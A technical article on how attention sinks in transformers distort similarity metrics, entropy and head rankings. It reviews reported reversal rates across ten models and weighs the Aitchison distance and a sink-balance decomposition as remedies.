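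Dropping the sink doesn't solve a separate problem caused by zero weights. They can make the divergence infinite, and heads that are all infinitely far away can't be ranked. Replacing zeros with a tiny number makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the number chosen. A token with weight 0.01 in the first row and zero in the second adds 0.092 nats if the replacement is $10^{-6}$ and 0.184 if it is $10^{-10}$. Either amount is comparable to the whole divergence from $p$ to $q$.

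JS divergence avoids the infinities, and applying the split to both of its halves gives

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \mathrm{JS}\big((s,1-s),(t,1-t)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-s)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\mu) + (1-t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\eta\parallel\mu)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the content distribution of the midpoint. The row with the weaker sink has more influence on $\mu$, because it contributes more content attention to the midpoint. This means that a reader can't usually recover the sink-dropped JS from a published sink-kept value, even knowing both sink masses. It is possible when the sink masses are equal, by dividing by $1-s$.

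### How far the metrics can still vary

Strong sinks also squeeze the metrics into narrow ranges. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that if both rows have a sink mass of at least $s_0$, where $s_0$ is above one half, then

$$1-\cos(p,q) < \frac{(1-s_0)^2}{s_0^2+(1-s_0)^2}, \qquad \lVert p-q\rVert < \sqrt{2}\,(1-s_0), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,q) < (1-s_0)\ln 2$$

| Sink mass of both rows at least | Cosine above | Euclidean distance below | JS below (nats) |
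|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.566 | 0.278 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.283 | 0.139 |
| 0.90 | 0.987 | 0.142 | 0.070 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.071 | 0.035 |

When two heads each have a sink mass of 0.8, their cosine similarity is above 0.94, their Euclidean distance is below 0.29 and their JS divergence is below 0.14 nats. Without a sink, the limits would be 0, 1.414 and 0.693. The bounds are as tight as possible. For example, the rows (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), with the sink first, have no content token in common, but their cosine is 0.941. Softmax never produces an exact zero without a mask, so real rows can approach the limits but not reach them.

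Both rows have the same mass $s_0$ on the sink, which adds nothing to the JS between them. They can differ only in the remaining $1-s_0$, and the JS between two distributions is at most $\ln 2$, so the JS between the rows is at most $(1-s_0)\ln 2$. The numerical limit depends on the units. *DeferKV* (2026), another method for compressing stored keys and values, computes JS with base-2 logarithms, which makes the maximum JS 1 and the limit at a sink mass of 0.8 equal to 0.20. Software that returns the square root of JS in nats would have a limit of 0.37 at the same sink mass.

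A fixed similarity threshold is unsafe when sinks are strong. Treating heads as duplicates when their cosine exceeds 0.9 would match every pair with sink masses of 0.8 or more, however they distribute the rest of their attention. Comparing average similarity between models is also risky, because the model with stronger sinks will tend to look more redundant. This casts doubt on the cosine evidence that Differential Transformer heads duplicate each other less, unless the models being compared have similar sink masses. It doesn't affect the separate evidence from the heads' features.

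Compression also affects measurements of what an efficient model loses. Sparse attention saves computation by keeping only some tokens in each row and rescaling their weights. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) proves that the JS divergence between the full row and the sparse row depends only on the share of attention $\alpha$ that the method discards. Working out the definition gives

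$$\mathrm{JS} = \ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha) - (2-\alpha)\ln(2-\alpha)\big]$$

Suppose a head has a sink mass of 0.90, and a method keeps the sink but discards half of the attention on content. This removes only 5% of the full row, so the divergence is 0.018 nats. If we exclude the sink, the method has discarded 50% of what remains, and the divergence is 0.216 nats. The smaller figure is a fair guide to how much attention was lost, but it would be a poor guide to whether the head can still attend to the right words.

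Rankings of heads by sink-kept JS seem repeatable, at least for rows averaged over many texts. When Papamichalis and Ruane used sink-kept JS to choose redundant heads within each layer, different samples of text led to nearly the same choices in the language models, with overlaps of 0.92 to 1.00 (where 1 means identical sets). This is evidence against their argument that the compressed range is comparable to estimation noise, so that the order of heads within it carries almost no information. The bounds don't imply that conclusion either, because JS would shrink without changing the order if all heads had the same sink mass. Small differences in sink mass can decide the rankings, which is a more serious problem than noise.

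### Reversal rates in ten models

Papamichalis and Ruane tested nine language models and one image model, ViT-B/16, to find out how often real heads produce reversals. They ran the language models on 2,000 passages from Wikipedia articles, each at least 192 tokens long, and the image model on 2,048 photographs. For the language models, they kept only the attention on the first 64 tokens and rescaled it to sum to one, so that every row covered the same tokens. They then took the geometric mean of each head's rows to get a single head signature.

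For each model, they drew 50,000 triples of heads, from the same or different layers, and checked which of two heads was nearer to the third under each convention. The table gives the percentage of triples for which the two conventions disagreed. If the conventions were unrelated, the rate would be 50%.

| Model | Mean sink mass: rows | Mean sink mass: signatures | Cosine | JS | Euclidean | Hellinger |
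|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 22.4 | 17.3 | 23.2 | 18.1 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.08 | 0.43 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 31.0 | 30.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.28 | 0.69 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 | 0.74 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 43.8 | 42.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.59 | 0.70 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 41.3 | 40.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 41.7 | 40.4 | 42.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 38.1 | 34.4 |
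| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.82 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 44.3 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 46.1 | 44.1 | 47.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 46.7 | 43.5 |

Reversal rates run from 17% for JS on the image model to 47% for Euclidean distance on Llama-3.2-1B. The last column shows that a less familiar metric doesn't help. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the weights and depends only on the sum $\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$. Fisher-Rao distance measures the angle between the same square roots and depends only on the same sum, so it always ranks heads in the same order as Hellinger distance and has the same reversal rate. In the worked example, the sum is 0.967 for $p$ and $q$ and 0.980 for $p$ and $r$, so $r$ is again nearer to $p$ when the sink is kept.

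The 47% reversal rate comes from random triples of heads, and it counts a reversal between two heads almost equally far from the third as much as one between two heads at clearly different distances. It therefore doesn't tell us what share of published comparisons are wrong. The rate for the image model also needs explaining, since its supposed sink holds only 4% of the attention. Removing any token and rescaling will change some rankings, so part of each rate may have nothing to do with sinks. Dropping an ordinary token in the same way would give a baseline.

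The main limit on the language-model figures is the window, which covers only the first 64 tokens of a 192-token passage. Most of the later queries are far from those tokens, so the rows leave out most attention to recent tokens. A head that always attends to the previous word is then represented only by the little attention it gives to the start of the passage. Rescaling each row to sum to 1 also inflates the sink's share. If a row gives 0.50 to the first token, 0.40 to recent tokens outside the window and 0.10 to the rest of the window, the sink's share rises from 0.50 to 0.83. Only the image model's rows are complete, covering all 197 tokens.

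Papamichalis and Ruane tested windows of 32, 64 and 128 tokens on GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-410M. These windows kept between 48% and 71% of the attention, and the JS reversal rates differed by only about 2 percentage points between them. This suggests that the exact window size matters little, but all three windows start at the first token, so the test doesn't show what would happen if recent tokens were included. The test also gives a rate of 40% for Llama-3.2-1B at 64 tokens, compared with 44.1% in the main results, which is a larger difference than those between windows.

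The reversal rates also depend on the type of average. A geometric mean strengthens a sink that many rows share, which is why the sink mass of Pythia-70M rises from 0.08 in its rows to 0.43 in its signatures. With ordinary averages the rates still run from 18% to 45%, so reversals don't require a geometric mean, but individual models can change a good deal. The JS rate for Pythia-160M, for example, falls from 44% to 29%. Neither set of rates measures reversals between individual attention rows. The main results come from three samples of text and triples for each model and vary by at most 0.4 points between samples, which shows only that the sampling is stable.

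Before running any of the models, Papamichalis and Ruane simulated the reversal rates they expected. They gave each artificial head a random sink mass around a chosen average and an unrelated, sharply peaked content distribution over 63 tokens. At average sink masses of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the simulated rates were 36%, 39% and 41% for cosine, 23%, 31% and 40% for JS, and 27%, 37% and 45% for Euclidean distance. The measured rates differ from these curves by 4.8 percentage points on average and 13 at most. This agreement is more convincing than it would be if the curves had been fitted afterwards, but it depends on placing each model at the sink mass of its signatures. The fit is also loose in places. For Pythia-160M, whose signatures have a sink mass of 0.69, the measured JS rate is 43.9%, compared with about 31% in the simulation.

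They also predicted that sink mass and reversal rates would both rise with model size. Average sink mass in the rows rose steadily across the five Pythia models, but the reversal rates did not. The JS rate peaked at 160 million parameters and was lower in all three larger models. GPT-2 has a higher sink mass than Pythia-160M but a much lower reversal rate. Sink mass therefore separates the image model from the two Llamas, which are at opposite extremes, but is a poor predictor of reversal rates for the models in between. How much sink mass varies between heads probably matters too, because JS and Euclidean rankings can't reverse when it is the same everywhere.

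These rates appear to have had no independent replication or published reply as of early October 2026. *Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry*, a conference paper from the same year, also measures attention weights relative to one another, using the mathematics behind the remedy that Papamichalis and Ruane propose. But it examines whether a model can still tell important tokens apart in long texts, so it doesn't test the reversal rates. Anyone can check the proofs of the theorem and the bounds, but the rates need a replication. It would be easy to run, because the models are public, the code is available, and Papamichalis and Ruane put the running time at about an hour on a single consumer graphics card. The most useful addition would be complete rows, with recent tokens included.

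## How a sink changes attention entropy

Heads $p$ and $q$ from the opening example divide their content attention in the same way, but $p$ has only about half the entropy of $q$. Entropy therefore depends on the sink, as distances do. The sink's effect on entropy is easier to analyse than its effect on distances because entropy splits exactly into a part for the sink and a part for the content.

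### The entropy identity

Substituting the row $p = (s,\ (1-s)\,\pi)$ into the definition of entropy gives

$$H(p) = -s\ln s - \sum_j (1-s)\,\pi_j \ln\big((1-s)\,\pi_j\big)$$

Splitting the logarithm as for KL divergence and collecting terms gives

$$H(p) = H_b(s) + (1-s)\,H(\pi), \qquad H_b(s) = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)$$

$H_b(s)$ is the entropy of the two-way split between sink and content. It is 0 when either side receives all the attention and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$ when each receives half. The second term is the content entropy multiplied by the share of attention that content receives. For $p$ the sum is 0.325 + 0.10 × 0.500 = 0.375, and for $q$ it is 0.611 + 0.30 × 0.500 = 0.761. Papamichalis and Ruane prove the identity for attention rows, but it doesn't depend on their measurements because it is an instance of the chain rule for Shannon entropy.

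The identity also implies that a large sink narrows the range of possible entropies. At a sink mass of 0.84, the average for Llama 3.2 1B, the entropy of a 64-token row is between 0.44 nats, when all the content attention falls on one token, and 1.10 nats, when it is spread evenly over the 63 content tokens. Without the sink, the entropies in these two cases would be 0 and 4.14 nats.

### Why a growing sink looks like sharper attention

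Suppose the content distribution stays fixed while the sink mass changes. The slope of the entropy is then

$$\frac{dH}{ds} = \ln\frac{1-s}{s} - H(\pi)$$

Attention entropy rises with the sink's share $s$ until $s = 1/(1+e^{H(\pi)})$, then falls. Here $e^{H(\pi)}$ is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy as the content attention. If a head spreads its content attention evenly over 20 tokens, entropy peaks at $s = 1/21$, where the sink receives as much attention as each content token.

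| Sink mass | Entropy (nats) | Equally weighted tokens with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 3.04 | 21 |
| 0.30 | 2.71 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 2.19 | 8.9 |
| 0.70 | 1.51 | 4.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.9 |

At a sink mass of 0.90, a head that divides its content attention evenly among 20 tokens has the same entropy as a head that attends evenly to about two. In a row of $D$ tokens, sink growth alone can lower the entropy by almost $\ln D$, its maximum value.

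Entropy peaks at a larger sink weight when the content distribution is more concentrated. For the content distribution (0.8, 0.2), the peak is at 0.38, so a sink that grows from 0 to 0.38 makes the head look more diffuse. The peak is always below one half, so once the sink holds more than half of a row's attention, further growth always makes the head look sharper. The sink holds more than half on average in most of the language models that Papamichalis and Ruane measured.

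### When dropping the sink reverses the order

Papamichalis and Ruane give two rows whose order depends on the convention:

$$P = (0.95,\ 0.025,\ 0.025), \qquad Q = (0.5,\ 0.4995,\ 0.0005)$$

With the sink kept, $P$ has an entropy of 0.233 nats and $Q$ has 0.697, so $P$ looks three times as focused. With the sink dropped, $P$ has 0.693, the maximum for two tokens, and $Q$ has 0.008. $P$ splits its content attention equally between two tokens, while $Q$ gives 99.9% of its content attention to one. An analyst who kept the sink when looking for heads that pick out a particular word would wrongly choose $P$.

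Such an inversion requires unequal sink masses. If both rows have the same $s$, the $H_b(s)$ terms cancel and

$$H(p) - H(q) = (1-s)\,\big(H(\pi_p) - H(\pi_q)\big)$$

where $\pi_p$ and $\pi_q$ are the two content distributions. The difference shrinks but keeps its sign. Matching rows on sink mass therefore fully protects the order of their entropies, whereas cosine rankings can still reverse.

Full entropy can rank two rows in the opposite order from content entropy even when their sink masses are much closer than 0.95 and 0.5. If one row has a sink mass of 0.84 and a content entropy of 2.0 nats, and another has 0.81 and 1.5 nats, their full entropies are 0.760 and 0.771 nats. The second row has slightly higher full entropy, although its attention to content is more focused, because the 0.03 difference in sink mass outweighs the 0.5-nat difference in content entropy.

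### Simulated and real layers

Papamichalis and Ruane simulated two models with 12 layers and 4,000 rows per layer to show how misleading an entropy curve could be. In the first, the sink mass rises from 0.06 to 0.85 with depth while the content distributions keep the same average spread. Mean entropy falls from 2.71 to 0.82 nats, a drop of 70%. In the second, the content becomes much more concentrated with depth while the sink mass falls from 0.70 to 0.05. Mean entropy falls from 1.73 to 1.27 nats, a drop of 27%, so their claim that it "barely moves" is too strong.

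Papamichalis and Ruane track the content with a measure based on logarithms of ratios instead of content entropy, but the expected content entropy can be calculated from how they generate the artificial rows. In the first model, it is about 2.65 nats in every layer, while full-row entropy drops by 70%. In the second, it also drops by 70%, from about 3.73 to 1.12 nats (the equivalent of going from 42 equally weighted tokens to 3), but full-row entropy drops by only 27%. Papamichalis and Ruane chose both the sink curves and the content, so the simulations show what can happen.

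Across all ten real models, average entropy and average content entropy moved in opposite directions on 50 of 168 steps from one layer to the next, or 30%. The rate ranged from 9% in the image model (one of 11 steps) to 47% in Llama 3.2 1B (seven of 15), though these counts are small. The rates were the same in all three samples of text or images, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation.

The count includes tiny changes as well as large ones, so it doesn't show that 30% of the important changes between layers are misleading. The language-model rows also cover only the first 64 tokens, which inflates the sink's share. The paper also describes the comparison inconsistently, as $H$ against $H(\pi)$ in the results table but as $H$ against the log-ratio measure in the protocol. The log-ratio measure can order rows differently from entropy because very small weights dominate it, so a replication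 should first establish which comparison the rates refer to.

### Entropy comparisons in recent studies

**Between layers.** *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that average entropy in the language model OPT-1.3B falls steadily from 3.91 nats in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23, and interprets this as "gradual, progressive refinement". It doesn't mention the sink when discussing these entropies, although it uses the sink to explain an anomaly in another test, where attention to a distant token jumped because that token was at the beginning of the sequence.

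If OPT-1.3B had no sink, the drop would mean that attention narrowed from the equivalent of about 50 equally weighted tokens to about two. But if the first layer had no sink and the content entropy never changed, a sink mass of about 0.89 in layer 23 would produce the same drop. Narrowing and a sink probably both contribute, but we can't tell the proportions from the published curve. The refinement account may still be right, but supporting it requires a curve of content entropy.

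In LLaMA-1B, the same study found an entropy minimum of 0.91 nats at layer 3, a peak of 2.25 at layer 8 and a second low of 1.02 at layer 14. It attributes the low at layer 3 to local syntax and the peak to broad integration of context. A sink that weakens in the middle layers would also produce a peak there. *Sparse Growing Transformer* describes layer-wise entropy as a direct measure of "attention uncertainty and contextual focus" and notes that its profile is stable across tasks. A sink could still explain the profile, because sinks form on most ordinary text whatever the task.

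*From Saliency to Discriminability* (2026) measures entropy in a model that processes images and text. It keeps only the attention from text tokens to image tokens, rescales each row to sum to one and averages the rows before computing entropy, so a sink on a text token can't affect the result. Entropy still varies strongly with depth, starting high in the shallow layers, falling to a minimum near layer 29 and then partly recovering. This is good evidence that entropy can fall with depth without a text sink. However, an image token could still act as a sink, like the high-norm patches in vision transformers.

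In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) investigated why language models' internal representations are more alike on problems that most of the models get wrong. For six models, they computed the entropy of each head's attention over all input positions and averaged it over heads and layers. Entropy was higher on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of −0.41 to −0.48. They conclude that on unsolvable problems "attention diffuses uniformly across input tokens", and that this makes the models' representations more alike.

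Their formula includes every input position and they never mention the sink in their main text, so the entropies are those of full rows. The correlation is valid for how attention is distributed overall, but it doesn't show that attention to the content became more even. If hard problems only weakened the sink from 0.84 to 0.80, the entropy of a row with a content entropy of 2 nats would rise from 0.76 to 0.90 nats, even if the row divided its attention among content tokens exactly as before. Part of their explanation could still hold in that case, because heads with weaker sinks mix in more information from other tokens, which might also make representations more alike. Usama and Chang acknowledge that the analysis is correlational. Correlating difficulty with $s$ and $H(\pi)$ separately would show which of them changes.

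*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies why long chains of reasoning fail, reports mean entropies from 3.87 nats in Llama 3.1 8B to 4.21 in Llama 3.3 70B. If sinks held half of the attention, a difference of about 0.05 in sink mass could produce that gap. Within each of the paper's five models, higher entropy goes with lower accuracy (correlations of −0.68 to −0.74). Differences in sink strength between models can't explain those correlations, but a sink that weakens as accuracy drops within one model could. This matters because the paper attributes the errors to diluted attention, and a weaker sink isn't the same as attention spreading over more content.

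*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) uses attention entropy to choose a layer for a method based on DoLa, which makes a model's answers more factual by contrasting the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. One of the paper's rules picks the earlier layer with the lowest attention entropy, on the hypothesis that concentrated attention may reflect reliance on specific evidence tokens. The rule averages the attention rows across heads and computes entropy over all past tokens, including the sink. The layer it picks may therefore be the one with the strongest sink, where the heads contribute least.

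On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this rule raised LLaMA-7B's score on questions with several correct answers to 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for DoLa. That gain doesn't depend on what low entropy means. The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker, because Sakai and colleagues also tested the opposite rule, which picks the layer with the highest entropy, and the two rules scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other in the other five models in their main results. Selecting layers by sink mass alone and by content entropy alone would be a better test.

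Computing entropy in several ways doesn't remove the sink's effect if every version includes the sink. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which scores the tokens of a model's responses by attention entropy, lists four versions: raw entropy, entropy divided by its maximum, entropy over the largest $k$ weights, and entropy over the first 256 positions. A first-token sink affects all four, including the two that discard tokens, because its weight is usually among the largest and its position is always among the first 256. Rescaling the remaining weights after discarding other tokens increases the sink's share. Agreement between the four versions is evidence that a result isn't caused by other artefacts, such as an effect of row length, but it doesn't rule out the sink as the cause.

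### The case for full-row entropy

Full-row entropy is still a valid measure of how concentrated a head's total attention is, including its attention to the sink. The sink belongs in the calculation when the question is whether a head draws on many tokens or almost entirely on one, because dropping it would make a head that attends almost entirely to the sink appear to draw on other tokens. Nishat and colleagues interpret entropy in this limited way, noting that lower values mean more concentrated attention but "do not identify the attended content".

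As Rizwan and colleagues point out, full-row entropy also doesn't require the analyst to know where the sink is. Content entropy can be badly wrong if the analyst drops the wrong token. Suppose a row gives 0.05 of its attention to the first token, 0.85 to a sink at the second token, and 0.10 split evenly among 20 other tokens. Dropping only the first token gives an entropy of 0.65 nats, which suggests a sharply focused head, while dropping both the first token and the sink gives 3.00 nats.

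Content entropy has another weakness when the sink is very strong. At a sink mass of 0.99, it describes how the head divides the remaining 1% of its attention, which has little effect on the output unless the value vectors are unusually long. Full-row entropy gives that division little weight, which is appropriate for measuring total allocation. $P$ in the inversion example is a milder case, since its content attention is perfectly even but makes up only 5% of the row.

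Papamichalis and Ruane recommend reporting $s$ and $H(\pi)$ in place of $H$, but reporting all three is better because it keeps the result comparable with earlier work and shows which part changed. If $H$ falls between two layers while $H(\pi)$ stays level, a change in the sink caused the drop. If $s$ stays level and $H(\pi)$ falls, attention to the content has become more concentrated. All three come from the same attention weights, so reporting them requires no extra runs of the model.

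The analyst has to compute all three for each row before averaging, because the identity applies to single rows and doesn't generally hold for averages of $s$ and $H(\pi)$. Suppose a head gives the sink all of its attention for half of its queries and none for the other half. Its average sink mass is 0.5, and $H_b(0.5)$ is 0.693 nats, but $H_b(s)$ is zero in every row. A reader therefore can't work out the average content entropy from only a published average entropy and average sink mass.

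## Separating the sink from the rest

The entropy identity separates the sink from the content in a single row. For two rows, the simplest equivalent is to report each row's sink mass and an ordinary metric between their content distributions. In the running example, these numbers show that $p$ and $q$ differ only in the sink, and that $p$ and $r$ differ only in the content.

Measuring the sink and the rest separately doesn't give a single ranking of heads, so an analyst who needs one nearest neighbour for a head must either ignore the sink or decide how much a difference in sink mass should count. The main alternatives to separating the sink are rank measures and distances based on ratios between weights.

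### Rank measures

A rank measure compares only how two heads order the tokens by attention weight. Spearman's correlation, for example, replaces each weight with its rank and correlates the ranks. Removing the sink doesn't change the order of the other tokens, so if the sink is the top token in every row, removing it can't change which of two heads is closer to a third, though it does change the coefficient, from 0.5 to −1 for $p$ and $r$. If the sink ranks lower in some heads, its position affects the comparison, so it is safer to drop it first.

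Ranks also don't depend on the softmax temperature, the number that divides all the scores before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the row flatter, but softmax preserves the order of the scores at every positive temperature, as *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) notes.

However, ranks ignore the size of the weights. The content distributions (0.98, 0.02) and (0.51, 0.49) have the same order, while (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) have opposite orders. In longer rows, tiny weights also add noise. Suppose 5 of 63 content tokens receive nearly all the content attention. The other 58 tokens form 1,653 of the 1,953 possible pairs, or 85%. Kendall's correlation, which counts how many pairs have the same order in two heads, would then mostly measure the order of tokens that get little attention from either head. Comparing only the top few tokens reduces the noise but requires the analyst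 to choose a cutoff.

### The Aitchison distance

Ratios between weights keep the size information that ranks discard, and they don't change when the analyst removes another token and rescales the rest. The statistician John Aitchison built a method on these ratios in 1982 and 1986, and it still dominates the analysis of proportions, according to *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023). He designed it for data such as the chemical make-up of a mixture, where only the relative amounts matter.

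The method starts with the centred log-ratio, which takes the logarithm of each weight and subtracts the average logarithm of the row:

$$\mathrm{clr}(p)_i = \ln p_i - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j}\ln p_j$$

The Aitchison distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two rows after this step:

$$d_A(p,q) = \lVert \mathrm{clr}(p)-\mathrm{clr}(q)\rVert$$

The centred log-ratios are (2.08, −0.34, −1.73) for $p$, (1.18, 0.11, −1.28) for $q$ and (2.08, −1.73, −0.34) for $r$. The distance from $p$ is therefore 1.102 to $q$ and 1.961 to $r$, so $q$ is nearer to $p$ even when the sink is included. The content distance, which applies the same formula to the content distributions, is 0 between $p$ and $q$ and 1.961 between $p$ and $r$.

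For attention, the centred log-ratio equals the row of attention scores minus its mean, as Lee (2026) points out in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*. The scores behind $p$ were 3.81, 1.39 and 0, with a mean of 1.73, and subtracting that mean gives the three numbers above. So the Aitchison distance measures how far apart two heads' scores are before the softmax, ignoring any constant added to a whole row. An analyst who has the scores can compute the distance directly from them, which avoids the problem of very small weights rounding to zero.

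Lee plots these centred scores for one head of Llama 3.2 1B reading 256 tokens of Dickens. They average about 6.1 for the first token, which is the sink, and 1.5 for a token's attention to itself. In terms of attention weights, the sink typically receives about 450 times the geometric mean of its row, and the current token about 4.5 times.

The size of an Aitchison distance also depends on a scaling convention. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (Yamada, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits the usual factor of one half from its formula, which makes every distance $\sqrt{2}$ times larger. Rankings are the same under both conventions, but published values may not be comparable.

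### The sink balance

Papamichalis and Ruane measure the sink on the same logarithmic scale. Their sink balance compares the sink's weight with the geometric mean $g$ of the content weights:

$$b(p) = \sqrt{\frac{D-1}{D}}\ \ln\frac{s}{g(p_1,\dots,p_{D-1})}$$

The geometric mean of 0.08 and 0.02 is 0.04, so $b(p) = 0.816 \times \ln(0.90/0.04) = 2.542$. The balance of $r$ is the same, and that of $q$ is 1.440. With $\pi$ and $\eta$ for the two content distributions, the squared distance then splits exactly:

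$$d_A(p,q)^2 = d_A(\pi,\eta)^2 + \big(b(p)-b(q)\big)^2$$

| Pair | Squared content distance | Squared difference in balance | Squared Aitchison distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0 | 1.215 | 1.215 |
| p and r | 3.844 | 0 | 3.844 |
| q and r | 3.844 | 1.215 | 5.058 |

Raising the sink's score relative to all the content scores moves the centred log-ratios in one direction, and shifting attention among the content tokens moves them at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared Aitchison distance is therefore the sum of a sink term and a content term. Dropping the sink removes the sink term, so it can never increase an Aitchison distance, whereas it raises the JS divergence between $p$ and $r$ tenfold.

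Even with the split, the full Aitchison distance still depends on the sink. If the sink masses of $p$ and $r$ rise together while that of $q$ stays at 0.70, the distance from $p$ to $r$ stays at 1.961 and the distance from $p$ to $q$ grows without bound. Above a sink mass of about 0.963, $r$ is nearer to $p$ than $q$ is, and dropping the sink reverses the ranking, as it does for JS. The other metrics reverse earlier, at sink masses between 0.82 and 0.88. Papamichalis and Ruane state this limit in their proofs.

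In the simulated heads, the full distance and the content distance differed on which head was closer in only 0.1% of triples. That rate is weak evidence about real models, because the artificial content was so uneven that content distances were much larger than the differences in balance. In the pruning tests on Llama 3.2 1B, the two distances led to very different results.

The balance also depends on how evenly attention is spread over the content. Uneven content has a lower geometric mean, which raises the balance even when $s$ stays the same. For example, the rows (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001) have the same sink mass, but their balances are 2.360 and 4.615, so the "sink" term makes up 18% of the squared distance between the rows. Reporting $s$ itself is clearer than reporting the balance.

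### Shared biases and temperatures

The main argument for log-ratios concerns two changes a transformer can make to its scores. A shared bias adds the same amount to a given token's score in both rows. A common temperature divides every score in every row by the same number.

Gu and colleagues describe the first token as a key bias, which is a natural example of a shared bias. Adding $\ln 10$ to the sink's score in both $p$ and $r$ raises each sink mass from 0.90 to 0.989. The JS divergence between the two distributions falls from 0.019 to 0.002, while their Aitchison distance stays at 1.961.

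A bias on a content token still affects some metrics after the analyst drops the sink. Adding $\ln 4$ to the last token's score changes the content distribution of $p$ from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.50, 0.50) and that of $r$ from (0.20, 0.80) to (0.06, 0.94). The content JS divergence falls from 0.193 to 0.134 and the cosine similarity rises from 0.471 to 0.750, but the content distance doesn't change. The content entropy rises from 0.500 to 0.693 nats for $p$ and falls from 0.500 to 0.224 nats for $r$.

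*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves that entropy rises with temperature unless all the scores are equal. Doubling the temperature of $p$ raises its entropy from 0.375 to 0.815 nats and lowers its sink mass from 0.90 to 0.69.

Changing the temperature of every head by the same factor can also reverse a JS ranking, even without a sink. For example, a head with the content distribution (0.80, 0.20) has a JS divergence of 0.051 from a head with (0.50, 0.50) and 0.041 from one with (0.973, 0.027), so the (0.973, 0.027) head is nearer. Doubling the temperature changes the divergences to 0.014 and 0.026, so the head that started at (0.50, 0.50) is now nearer. That head is nearer by content distance at both temperatures, because the distances are 0.980 and 1.554 before the change and exactly half as large after it.

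| Metric | Same bias added to both rows | Same temperature for all rows | Sink removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, Euclidean, JS | Ranking can change | Ranking can change | Ranking can change |
| Entropy | Order can change | Order can change | Order can change |
| Order of content tokens | Can change | No change | No change |
| Full Aitchison distance | No change | All distances scale equally | Ranking can change |
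| Content distance | No change | All distances scale equally | No change |

Papamichalis and Ruane say that *Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry* corroborates their use of a linear relation between temperature scaling and the Aitchison distance, because Hilton-Jones, Norman and Zhu derived the relation independently in that paper. The independent derivation corroborates the mathematics, but not the claim that a metric for comparing heads should behave this way.

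The guarantee for the Aitchison distance also requires every head to have the same temperature. Heads differ in how sharply they attend, so separate temperatures are more realistic. Flattening (0.80, 0.20) with a temperature of 2 gives (0.667, 0.333), which is at a content distance of 0.490 from the original. The cosine of the centred log-ratios is 1 for this pair, and separate temperatures never change it, but a shared bias can. Every metric that Papamichalis and Ruane examine is affected by separate temperatures, a shared bias, or both.

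### Five axioms and their critics

Papamichalis and Ruane prove that, for rows of a fixed length, the Aitchison distance is the only one, up to a constant factor, that meets five conditions:

1. It is a metric, which means that it is symmetric, zero only for identical rows, and never longer than a detour through a third row.
2. A shared bias leaves it unchanged.
3. Multiplying all the scores by a number multiplies the distance by the size of that number.
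4. It obeys the parallelogram law. If $N(u)$ is the distance between a row with centred scores $u$ and a uniform row, then $N(u+v)^2 + N(u-v)^2 = 2N(u)^2 + 2N(v)^2$.
5. Relabelling the tokens in the same way in both rows leaves it unchanged.

The second condition makes the distance depend only on the difference between the two rows' scores. The first and third make the distance the length of that difference. The fourth requires the length to come from an inner product, as in ordinary geometry, and the fifth gives every token equal weight.

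The parallelogram law is the easiest condition to reject, because no operation in a transformer corresponds to it. Summing the absolute differences between centred log-ratios, instead of their squares, gives a distance that satisfies the other four conditions but breaks this law. For the score patterns (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), the left side of the law is 20 and the right side is 16. Yamada and colleagues write that Aitchison's geometry is "not a modeling choice" because it is the only structure that respects the invariances of proportions. This counterexample, from Papamichalis and Ruane themselves, shows that the claim is too strong.

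A critic could also object to treating all tokens as interchangeable. The reason for separating out the sink is that it differs from the other tokens, yet the fifth condition gives it the same status. Suppose that only content tokens are interchangeable. The remaining conditions then allow any positive weight $\lambda$ on the sink term:

$$d_\lambda^2 = d_A(\pi,\eta)^2 + \lambda\,\big(b(p)-b(q)\big)^2$$

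The axioms therefore can't settle how much the sink should count, the same problem as with reporting two separate numbers. Papamichalis and Ruane suggest estimating $\lambda$ from the effects of switching heads off, but leave this to future work. Because tokens are interchangeable, a head attending to the fifth token is also as different from one attending to the sixth as from one attending to the sixtieth. The other metrics in the table share this limitation.

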